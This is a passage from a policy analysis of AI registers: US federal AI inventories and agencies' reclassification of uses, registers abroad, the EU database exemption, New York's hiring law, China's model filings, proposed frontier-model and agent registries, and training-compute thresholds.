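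The researchers linked entries mainly by title. Within each agency, they first paired entries with identical or nearly identical titles. They then scored every remaining pair from 0 to 1, giving the title 72 percent of the weight, the description 20 percent and the bureau 8 percent. An algorithm picked the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the first author reviewed the likely ones. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" counted as the same use, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not. This produced 1,332 links between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and 150 uses that the researchers could follow through all three editions.

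That leaves 801 of the 2,133 entries from 2024, more than a third, without a match in 2025. Agencies may have dropped those uses, or renamed, merged or split them. Because the method depends on titles and descriptions, it is most likely to miss the entries that agencies rewrote most, so the study may understate how much the record changed.

The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the latest year's growth at 105 percent, from a 2024 total of 1,757. The growth is 69 percent if the 2024 total is 2,133, the figure from Das and colleagues. The lower total may predate some agencies' entries, but nobody seems to have reconciled the two. Neither percentage measures growth in the AI that agencies use, because the inventory also includes planned and discontinued systems. Of the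 1,332 uses that the researchers traced into 2025, 579 were deployed, 313 were still in pre-deployment and 258 had been retired.

The form changed as well, from 10 fields in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2025 edition followed the new administration's memo. It added questions about staff training and fail-safes but dropped questions about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, whether people knew that an agency was using AI on them, and whether they could opt for a human instead. Agencies left fewer blanks on the shorter form. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44.4 percent in 2023 to 99.3 percent in 2025, largely because agencies now picked from a fixed list. This made the answers easier to count but less informative about how each system works. In 2023, officials writing in their own words named methods such as convolutional neural networks,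 while the 2025 list offers "computer vision".

Commercial AI is the kind federal employees are most likely to use, but its records lost the most detail and are now the least detailed. The share of agencies that reported using it to summarize long reports rose from 39.0 percent in 2024 to 86.7 percent in 2025, partly because an agency could now answer once for all its offices. Of the 45 agencies in the separate commercial file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The file has a column for the number of licenses, as USITC's version shows, but none for the data employees put into Copilot or who checks its output.

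### Leaving the high-impact class

In the 2024 edition, agencies reported whether a use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. The 2025 edition merged the first three categories into "high-impact" and had an intermediate label for uses that an agency had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Das and colleagues traced how agencies reclassified the linked uses.

| Class in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, judged not | Not high-impact | Blank |
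|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other (15) | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Agencies kept 84 percent of the rights- or safety-impacting uses in the top class. They moved the other 44 out of it, so they no longer had to answer the nine questions about those uses. Agencies had to give a written reason for the intermediate label but not for "not high-impact", and they gave none for 18 of the 28 uses they moved straight to "not high-impact". The merged definition covers the same kinds of effects as the two it replaced, so the new wording probably explains few of these moves. Some systems may have changed, or their 2024 labels may have been too cautious.

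When agencies did have to give a reason, it was often generic. The 109 justifications in the intermediate class used only 69 distinct texts. Most of the repetition came from the Justice Department, which used the same sentence, a negated version of OMB's definition, for all 32 of its entries. The other 77 justifications used at least 68 different texts, but some were no more informative. The Energy Department, for example, said it had not yet determined the impact.

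The Justice Department uses LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product. It described the product's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025, but moved it from the rights-impacting class to the intermediate one. In 2024 the department had left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 the question no longer applied, so the entry was complete without the overdue answer. A system's label can depend on which office fills in the form. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 edition. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

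Agencies reclassified more uses around the April 2026 deadline for putting safeguards in place. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Energy Department had relabeled two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

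An office assistant is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the Energy Department's new labels may well be correct. But the department applied them only when the old ones were about to bring duties. As with the French firms that reported 49 employees, a change at the point where duties begin suggests that incentives played a part. But no records equivalent to the French payroll data show a federal AI system's true impact.

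In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection removed a mobile identity tool for travelers from the high-impact class without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard answers it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its license plate reader from deployed to pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". Other changes improved the record. The department explained one downgrade, moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact class, and disclosed that ICE had used a translation tool since June 2025, a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

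### One entry, rewritten

Hurricane Score was a tool that ICE first used in February 2019 to rate people living in the community while their immigration cases were pending. It gave each person a score from one to five, and a higher score meant a higher predicted risk that the person would abscond.

In the 2024 entry, ICE named false positives and bias as the main sources of uncertainty, and said that error analysis and performance monitoring addressed both. It listed country of origin among the tool's demographic features and reported an established process for contesting an outcome. Das and colleagues found that in the 2025 entry, ICE had removed bias from its account of uncertainty and country of origin from the features. ICE now described the score "as one of many factors" in managing a case, and said that the law ruled out an appeal. It still acknowledged that a wrong score could lead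 to stricter or more lenient requirements for someone. ICE did not explain any of the revisions, and it retired the tool in July 2026.

The two entries don't show whether ICE removed country of origin from the model or only from the form. Removing it from the model would have changed how ICE scored people, which critics of the tool might welcome. If ICE changed only the form, people got the same scores and the public knew less about them. OMB's rules require a retired use to appear in only one more edition, so anyone who later wants to know how ICE scored these people will have to find an old file.

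Most of the rewriting did not follow that pattern of risk. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department accounted for 89 percent of the answers that newly appeared in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 84 percent of those that disappeared. Veterans Affairs had answered the question about personal information for nearly all its entries in 2024, then left it blank for all 159 in 2025. One of these was the Care Assessment Needs Score, whose 2024 entry had listed patients' laboratory results, medications and social history as data, and race or ethnicity among the model's features.

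An agency that wanted to hide particular systems would leave gaps in the entries for those systems, not across the whole department. These department-wide gaps look more like the result of an office handling the form differently from one year to the next. Some gaps are also due to timing. In the 2025 edition, 102 deployed high-impact entries had no information on potential impacts. Of these, 94 belonged to Veterans Affairs, which filled in its safeguard fields once the April deadline arrived.

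### Registers in other countries

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations appeared in it. About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees, and the entries mostly described technical capabilities and time savings. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which helps flag high-risk travelers and goods, draws on 28 personal information banks, more than any other system in the register. Its entry gives almost no information about what an officer does with a flag, or whether a flag is advice or an order to search.

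The study also looked for Chinook, the widely criticized software that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, but found no entry under that name. The immigration department may have left it out on purpose, listed it under another name, or decided that it isn't AI, and readers can't tell which from the register. A missing entry in the American inventory is just as ambiguous, although OMB tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. Canada has promised a second register by the end of 2026. If its entries don't have permanent ID numbers, researchers will have to match them to the first register's by title, as they did with the inventories in the United States.

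Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first city registers in September 2020. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them as a way to make AI a normal public service, and argued that the mere possibility of someone watching would improve how cities used it. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the registers disclosed very little. Amsterdam's then had three entries and Helsinki's had five, covering such things as parking control, chatbots and the sorting of complaints about public spaces. Participation was voluntary, and neither register contained anything about policing or welfare, where automated systems had done some of the worst harm. Earlier in 2021, the Dutch government had fallen after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud.

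The scandal is more an argument for a wider register than evidence against Amsterdam's, because the tax office's systems belonged to the national government and a city register could not have listed them. Cath and Jansen's point about selection is stronger. The parking entry covered the city's own scanning cars but not the commercial ones on the same streets. Another entry described a camera system that monitored whether people kept 1.5 meters apart during the pandemic, but left out the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. In the summer of 2021 the city removed the camera entry from the register's home page without saying why. A resident who relied on the register would have concluded that AI in Amsterdam was mostly used for parking and complaints. Cath and Jansen call this sort of reassurance "ethics theater". Their counts cover the registers' first year, not how either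 city's list has developed since.

Britain has a national template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to publish records describing their algorithmic tools. As in Canada, the published records do not show which tools a department left out. The template itself can also have gaps. A comparison of registers across 72 countries, which Das and colleagues cite, found that most share a core of descriptive fields but rarely cover appeals, risks or outside evaluation.

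### Consultation and refusal

Some agencies consult the public before they adopt an AI system and then write up what people said. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that these write-ups fall into a "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories of the record before anyone speaks. It therefore records comments that fit those categories, such as a worry about data security, but leaves out a demand not to use the system at all. The argument extends Scott's account of state simplification from land and names to public opinion. Pandey and Saxena tested it by closely reading 22 documents about three American systems, noting who speaks in each document, how their views are described, and what the document omits that people said elsewhere.

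Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software to score families when someone calls its child welfare hotline. The county says community engagement was a priority and that it held six meetings on the project. Its evaluation lists service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as outside participants. Parents whose records go into the score do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Participants discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and the county explained that it would not. Research with affected families had raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. No official document records anyone accepting or rejecting that objection.

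Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or city council approval. When it came up for renewal in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member answered that crime victims wanted every possible tool, and the council voted to extend the contract. Pandey and Saxena say that the record turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another. But their source for the meeting is a report by the local radio station WDET, which quoted Petty. The council heard her demand and voted it down, a political defeat that a perfect transcript probably would not have prevented.

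Oakland, California, partly escaped the trap. Its surveillance ordinance bars the city from acquiring surveillance technology until the council has considered the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this:

- the law contained a power to refuse before any particular consultation began;
- the body that reviewed proposals was independent of the police;
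- the city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful;
- review continued every year after approval.

The commission only partly avoided this problem because it had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested.

The four conditions are plausible, but they come from one city with unusually well-organized campaigners, and the study does not show which of them mattered. It rests on two researchers' interpretation of texts, with no statistics on how often they agreed. It is most convincing on Allegheny, where a specific objection is missing from the official documents. Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong if a well-designed consultation gave a community real control over a public AI system without any legal authority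 behind it. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

The federal inventory has a small version of the same problem. The 2024 form included a question about how agencies had consulted "groups affected by this AI use case" and a box for explaining other answers. The 2025 question covers "end users of this AI use case and the public", and agencies select answers from a list. An agency can report that it held a hearing, but the field has no space to record that most of the people there asked it to drop the system. Agencies may rarely have such objections to report. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the general absence of public consultation on these systems and the brevity of the inventory's descriptions, most of which are a single sentence.

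### The case for incomplete registers

Nearly everything critics know about the gaps in these registers comes from the registers themselves. Das and colleagues could count unexplained reclassifications because OMB had published both the old labels and the new ones. FedScoop compared the January and July files and found that Customs and Border Protection had erased its safeguard answers. The inventory form asked whether each project used personal information, so New America could calculate in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* that 63 percent of Homeland Security's entries for 2024 did not answer, though most of these were new or retired projects.

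Auditors and reporters also use the inventories to decide where to look. Congress's auditor, GAO, chose 12 agencies for a review of generative AI because they had publicly reported using it, then read 11 agencies' inventories and interviewed officials. Government Executive counted 25 uses of Anthropic's Claude in the 2025 edition, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. That count became more useful when the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. The entries improved for a time. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* welcomed Homeland Security's 158 active entries in the 2024 edition, compared with 67 entries in 2023, and noted that the new edition cleared up inconsistencies in the old one.

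This is a good reason to keep flawed registers, but it depends on a lot of work by people outside government, who have to save old copies, match entries by hand and know enough to recognize an odd change. They are also much better at catching changes to an entry than at finding a system that was never listed. The Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, so before then outsiders had none of its entries to compare.

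Das and colleagues propose remedies that would require little from agencies. Each AI use would have a permanent public number, and old answers would stay visible beside new ones. An agency that changed a classification would say whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. The file would also distinguish between overdue answers, questions that no longer apply and information protected by law. The latest edition doesn't show whether an answer is missing because OMB dropped the question, the agency reclassified the use, an official left the field blank, or the AI itself changed.

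Only the last of these is a change in what the government does with AI, and there is little evidence for it. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards, and NASA said it had removed those that fell short. If so, the rule worked as OMB intended. A register would distort the use of AI if, for instance, an agency chose a worse tool because it was easier to describe, or kept a good one in a small pilot for years to avoid the nine questions. The studies of these registers could not have detected either, because they compared documents and did not observe agencies at work. A good first test would be to compare the number of plates ICE's license plate reader scanned before and after July 2026, which would show whether ICE had cut the program back to a pilot or had only relabeled it as one.

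## Registration of private AI systems and models

A company classifying its own AI system has at least as much reason as a government agency to choose the label with fewer duties, because the duties cost money and the filing may help competitors. There is also no complete list of the firms that build or use AI, whereas a register of government AI starts from a known list of agencies. Laws and proposals for private AI therefore differ most in who decides which systems must be registered and who would notice a missing one.

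### The European database and its exemption

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act as it now stands. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its supplier (the "provider") must register itself and the system in an EU database. The entry includes the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. Public authorities that use the system then register their use. Private employers and banks do not register theirs, so the database will show that a hiring tool exists but not which firms screen applicants with it.

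Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and those entries omit the description of data and logic. Nobody has to approve an entry before the system goes on sale. National authorities can investigate later, and a provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A separate rule, based on training compute, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the Commission.

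Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for one of the listed areas. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
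- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. By this test, software that converts résumés to a common format is probably exempt from the high-risk category, while software that ranks applicants probably isn't. Software that summarizes each résumé for a recruiter is harder to classify, and its vendor makes the initial decision. A vendor that decides its system is exempt must document its assessment before the product goes on sale, show it to an authority on request, and register the system.

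In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop that last requirement. It considered registering these systems an excessive compliance burden, according to the legal network GALA's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Sixty civil society groups, public authorities and individuals wrote to EU lawmakers in protest. One of them, the digital rights network EDRi, argued in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the change could turn the act into a form of self-regulation, and noted that the Commission itself estimated a company would save about €100. The EU's data protection bodies also advised against the change because they thought it would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

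The €100 estimate makes cost a weak argument against registration. A better argument for the Commission's side would be that thousands of entries for harmless formatting tools make the doubtful ones harder to find. But an authority can ask to see an assessment only if it knows the system exists. Without registration, it would have to learn of the system from a complaint, a competitor or the press.

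GVZH, a Maltese law firm, reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the Commission's proposed deletion and simplified the entry instead. Parliament passed the final text on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It describes the registration of exempt systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removes two of the nine fields, the list of countries where the system is available and the short summary of the grounds for the exemption.

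An entry will name the condition the provider relies on, such as "narrow procedural task", without explaining why it applies. For police and migration systems, the closed section omits even the condition. Some summaries of the reasons would surely have been boilerplate, as many were in the American federal inventory, but even boilerplate can be informative. The Justice Department's 32 identical sentences showed how little it had explained.

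The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2, 2027 for areas such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention the registration article, but providers can hardly register systems as high-risk or exempt before the rules for classifying them apply. Most systems on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Nobody yet knows how often providers will exempt themselves.

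### New York's hiring law

New York City has more experience with letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Employers file nothing with the city, so the only public record is what they post on their own websites.

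The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, an impact ratio of 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help an applicant who sues.

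The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A recruiter who treats the score as one factor among several is not covered, and an outsider cannot tell how much weight the score actually gets. A broad definition, however, could have covered too much. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) recalls that during an earlier attempt to oversee the city's own automated decisions, officials worried that the rules "would apply to every calculator and Excel document".

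Lucas Wright and colleagues' 2024 study *Null Compliance* had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers probably used no such tool, some may have decided that theirs was outside the law, and some may have broken it. The law does not require an employer to say which, so the researchers could not count a missing audit as a violation, a condition they called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, but employers with bad ratios also had an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to them.

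A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law mostly waited for complaints, and had received two in about two years. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, since applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

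The New York evidence is useful in the European dispute. If the city's employers had been obliged to register the tools they considered exempt, Wright and colleagues could have separated those who claimed an exemption from those who said nothing, though they still could not have told who was lying. The comparison isn't exact, because the European duty falls on the vendor, which doesn't control how much weight a recruiter gives a score. But the evidence supports Parliament and the Council in keeping the entry, and suggests that they gave up something valuable when they removed the summary of grounds.

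### China's filings

China runs two overlapping schemes for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, a category that includes most public chatbots. The older scheme, in force since March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online speech, within ten working days of launching a service. They submit their name, the algorithm's type and use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The agency published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022.

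The second scheme dates from August 2023 and covers generative AI. A company has to complete it before offering a model to the public. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration examines the company's security assessment and tests the model, then sends the file to the national office. A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and continuing with discrimination, commercial offenses and violations of privacy. The company needs

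- at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, with acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000;
- at least 500 questions the model should refuse, with refusals on at least 95 percent of a sample;
- at least 500 questions it should answer, with refusals on no more than 5 percent of a sample.

The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refuses all political questions would fail. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

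By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025 the total was 611, and another 306 applications that ran on an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. The public list gives each service's name, company, region and filing date, but not its test results. Applications have to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers and business partners can check it.

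"Licensing" is a better word for this than "filing", the term Chinese officials use, and Hadfield refers to the question bank as part of a standard for licensing AI models. According to Guha and colleagues, officials mainly keep track of an activity under registration, while under licensing they review it and decide whether to permit it. Guha and colleagues add that some schemes called registration work as licensing.

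Unlike the European database, the Chinese scheme is meant to change the systems it records, by making developers train or filter their models to give certain answers and withhold others. But developers can still teach to the test, as the contractors in Texarkana did. A developer that writes its own 2,000 questions can tune the model until it passes them, and the score is then a weaker guide to how the model answers questions that were left out. The officials' own tests partly guard against this.

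### A confidential register of frontier models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register any model at least somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would tell the government a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. To protect trade secrets, only the government would see the filings, a deliberate contrast with the EU's public database.

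The developer would not have to pass any test, but the government could impose penalties and cancel the registration if a filing were incomplete or deceptive. Hadfield writes that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge, rather than the point at which models become dangerous, and that she expected it to move as models improved.

The most original part of the proposal is its method of enforcement. A business that bought access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, and using an unregistered one would be illegal. Hadfield compares this to employers' duty to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. An unregistered developer would lose its customers, even if it was foreign and the government had no power to inspect it. Buyers could do much of the monitoring, so the government would not have to find every model itself.

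The government could also use the same check to halt the use of models. Suppose one developer reports that its new model has a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet tested for. The government could suspend the registrations of the models concerned while it investigated, and every business customer would have to stop using them. For this to work quickly, customers' software would need a way to confirm a model's status, possibly each time it sent the model a request.

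The switch acts on customers, so its reach depends on who runs the model. It would work best on a model that a company hosts on its own servers and sells to businesses. If someone has downloaded the model, the copy keeps working after the suspension, and a user who ignores the law may be impossible to find. Hadfield treated this as a question for later because the open-weight models of the time were considerably smaller than GPT-4. The question is now more pressing. In December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models.

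*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, develops the idea into a detailed design. A developer would register a model before deploying it publicly and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the company, the model's size and architecture, its training compute and data, the hardware, the security measures, the results of the developer's own tests, the model's functions, and how the developer monitors it after release. To limit the work, a developer could group models into families and keep full records only for the most capable members. A developer that failed to comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover.

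McKernon and colleagues want the register to ask mostly for information that developers already have, and they cite existing registers for chemicals, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens as precedents. But in the American program for pathogens and toxins, inspectors confirm what laboratories have reported, and officials run background checks on key staff. Without similar checks, a register of AI models would mostly record developers' unverified claims.

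### Registering AI agents

Hadfield has since extended the idea to AI agents, systems that take a general instruction, plan how to carry it out and act through tools such as email or a web browser. Her example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, who proposed giving an agent $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. The agent might have to sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices. If it sold a faulty product, the customer would need to know whom to sue, but the person who gave the instruction might be impossible to identify.

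Hadfield proposes that each agent, like a registered company, have a public, lasting identity linked to a responsible person or business. This register would have to be public because customers, suppliers and courts need it, whereas her register of frontier models is meant to inform the government. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, and the government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, which would soon make the agent useless. Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually let agents own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in their own names. She notes that they would then need assets or insurance to pay claims, since otherwise a plaintiff could win a case and be unable to collect.

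The hardest practical question may be what counts as one agent. Companies have to file paperwork to merge or split, but a user can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening. If each copy needed its own entry, the register would fill with agents that no longer existed. If all the copies shared an entry, a customer might not be able to show which copy made a promise. Linking every copy to the same responsible company would be enough for most lawsuits, provided that company could be made to pay.

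### Whether a register can work

Guha and colleagues wrote the fullest critique of AI registration. One of them, Cuéllar, had helped propose the national registry a year earlier. They doubt that officials could define which models must register. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk of catastrophe, and a model that falls below a threshold on release may exceed it later, after users fine-tune it or connect it to other software. Developers can also design around a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones just below the limit. A developer might similarly adjust a model to do badly on the test that decides whether it must register.

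Hadfield argues that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge, not the level of risk. This answers part of the objection, because a register meant only to inform is still useful with a few harmless entries. But missing the models that matter most would defeat its purpose, and an adjusted test score would keep those models off the register.

Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and feared that even a small share of them could overwhelm a regulator. This is a serious objection to a register of every model, but a weaker one to Hadfield's register, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and the design groups related models together. The objection applies more strongly to the EU's database.

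Their best evidence concerns verification and comes from clinical trials. American law requires trial sponsors to report results to a public database, and sponsors can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials had broken the rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Under Hadfield's proposal, buyers would help enforce registration because they would lose access to an unregistered model. But they could check only that an entry exists, and checking whether it is true requires access to the developer's records or to the model itself.

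Guha and colleagues also see benefits in registration. A register gives each system a name, so an incident database can tell when two reports concern the same system. Hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, according to research the article cites, so the duty to register may improve behavior even when officials don't verify each filing. The article also suggests borrowing a rule from clinical trials and having developers register their planned tests in advance, which would make it harder to run ten tests and report only the best three.

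The burden on open research is harder to judge. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from academics and open-source developers, and a demanding register could slow the people who inform the government. McKernon and colleagues try to avoid this with a high threshold and a short form. Even so, a form that takes a large company's compliance staff a week could take a small laboratory much longer.

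### The bills in Congress

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to register advanced general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses, with an independent body. The main proposals of late 2026 put more emphasis on testing models and stopping dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of these proposals, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

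Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which makes it a licensing scheme in Guha and colleagues' sense. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

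A regulator can't block a model it doesn't know exists, so all three would depend on some form of notice from developers, whatever the bills call it. McKernon and colleagues would require notice before public deployment, and the MONITOR Act's approval also comes before release, but a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before reaching either point.

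## Training-compute thresholds

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of operations, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule based on training compute can apply to a developer before it finishes a model, because the developer can estimate the compute while planning the training run.

### Why regulators chose compute

In 2023, officials in Washington and Brussels who were looking for a proxy for a model's abilities had good reason to consider compute. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships in which a model's error at predicting text falls as compute rises. Models with a lower error also tended to be better at other tasks, including dangerous ones such as hacking. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add some practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and it tracks cost, so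 a high threshold spares small firms. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's methods. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

The outside check is weaker for some of the largest developers. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so no cloud company has a bill that an official could compare with Google's figure.

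For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. To process a token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which makes six. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters and 4 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs about

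6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly five times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. If this model used a tenth of them, N in the formula would be 2 × 10¹⁰ and the total would be 4.8 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

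A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Chips in real training runs average less than full speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, training the dense model above would take 25,000 of these chips about 25 weeks. An inspector with records of the chips and their running time could make the same calculation.

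### What goes into the count

The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with further training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. But they also cited research in which later improvements that added little to the compute count raised a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

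The later stages have since become much larger and are harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, including failed ones, and sometimes into running a second model to grade them. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models have written. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

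Suppose a small model takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on a trillion tokens generated by a larger model. If the larger model uses a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, generating the text takes another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose also that training the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶. The small model's total could then be 5 × 10²⁴, 7 × 10²⁴ or more than 3 × 10²⁶, depending on whether it includes generating the text and training the larger model. If the larger model is a competitor's, the small model's developer may not know how many parameters it has.

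The EU and California count training compute differently. The preamble to the EU's act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as published by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

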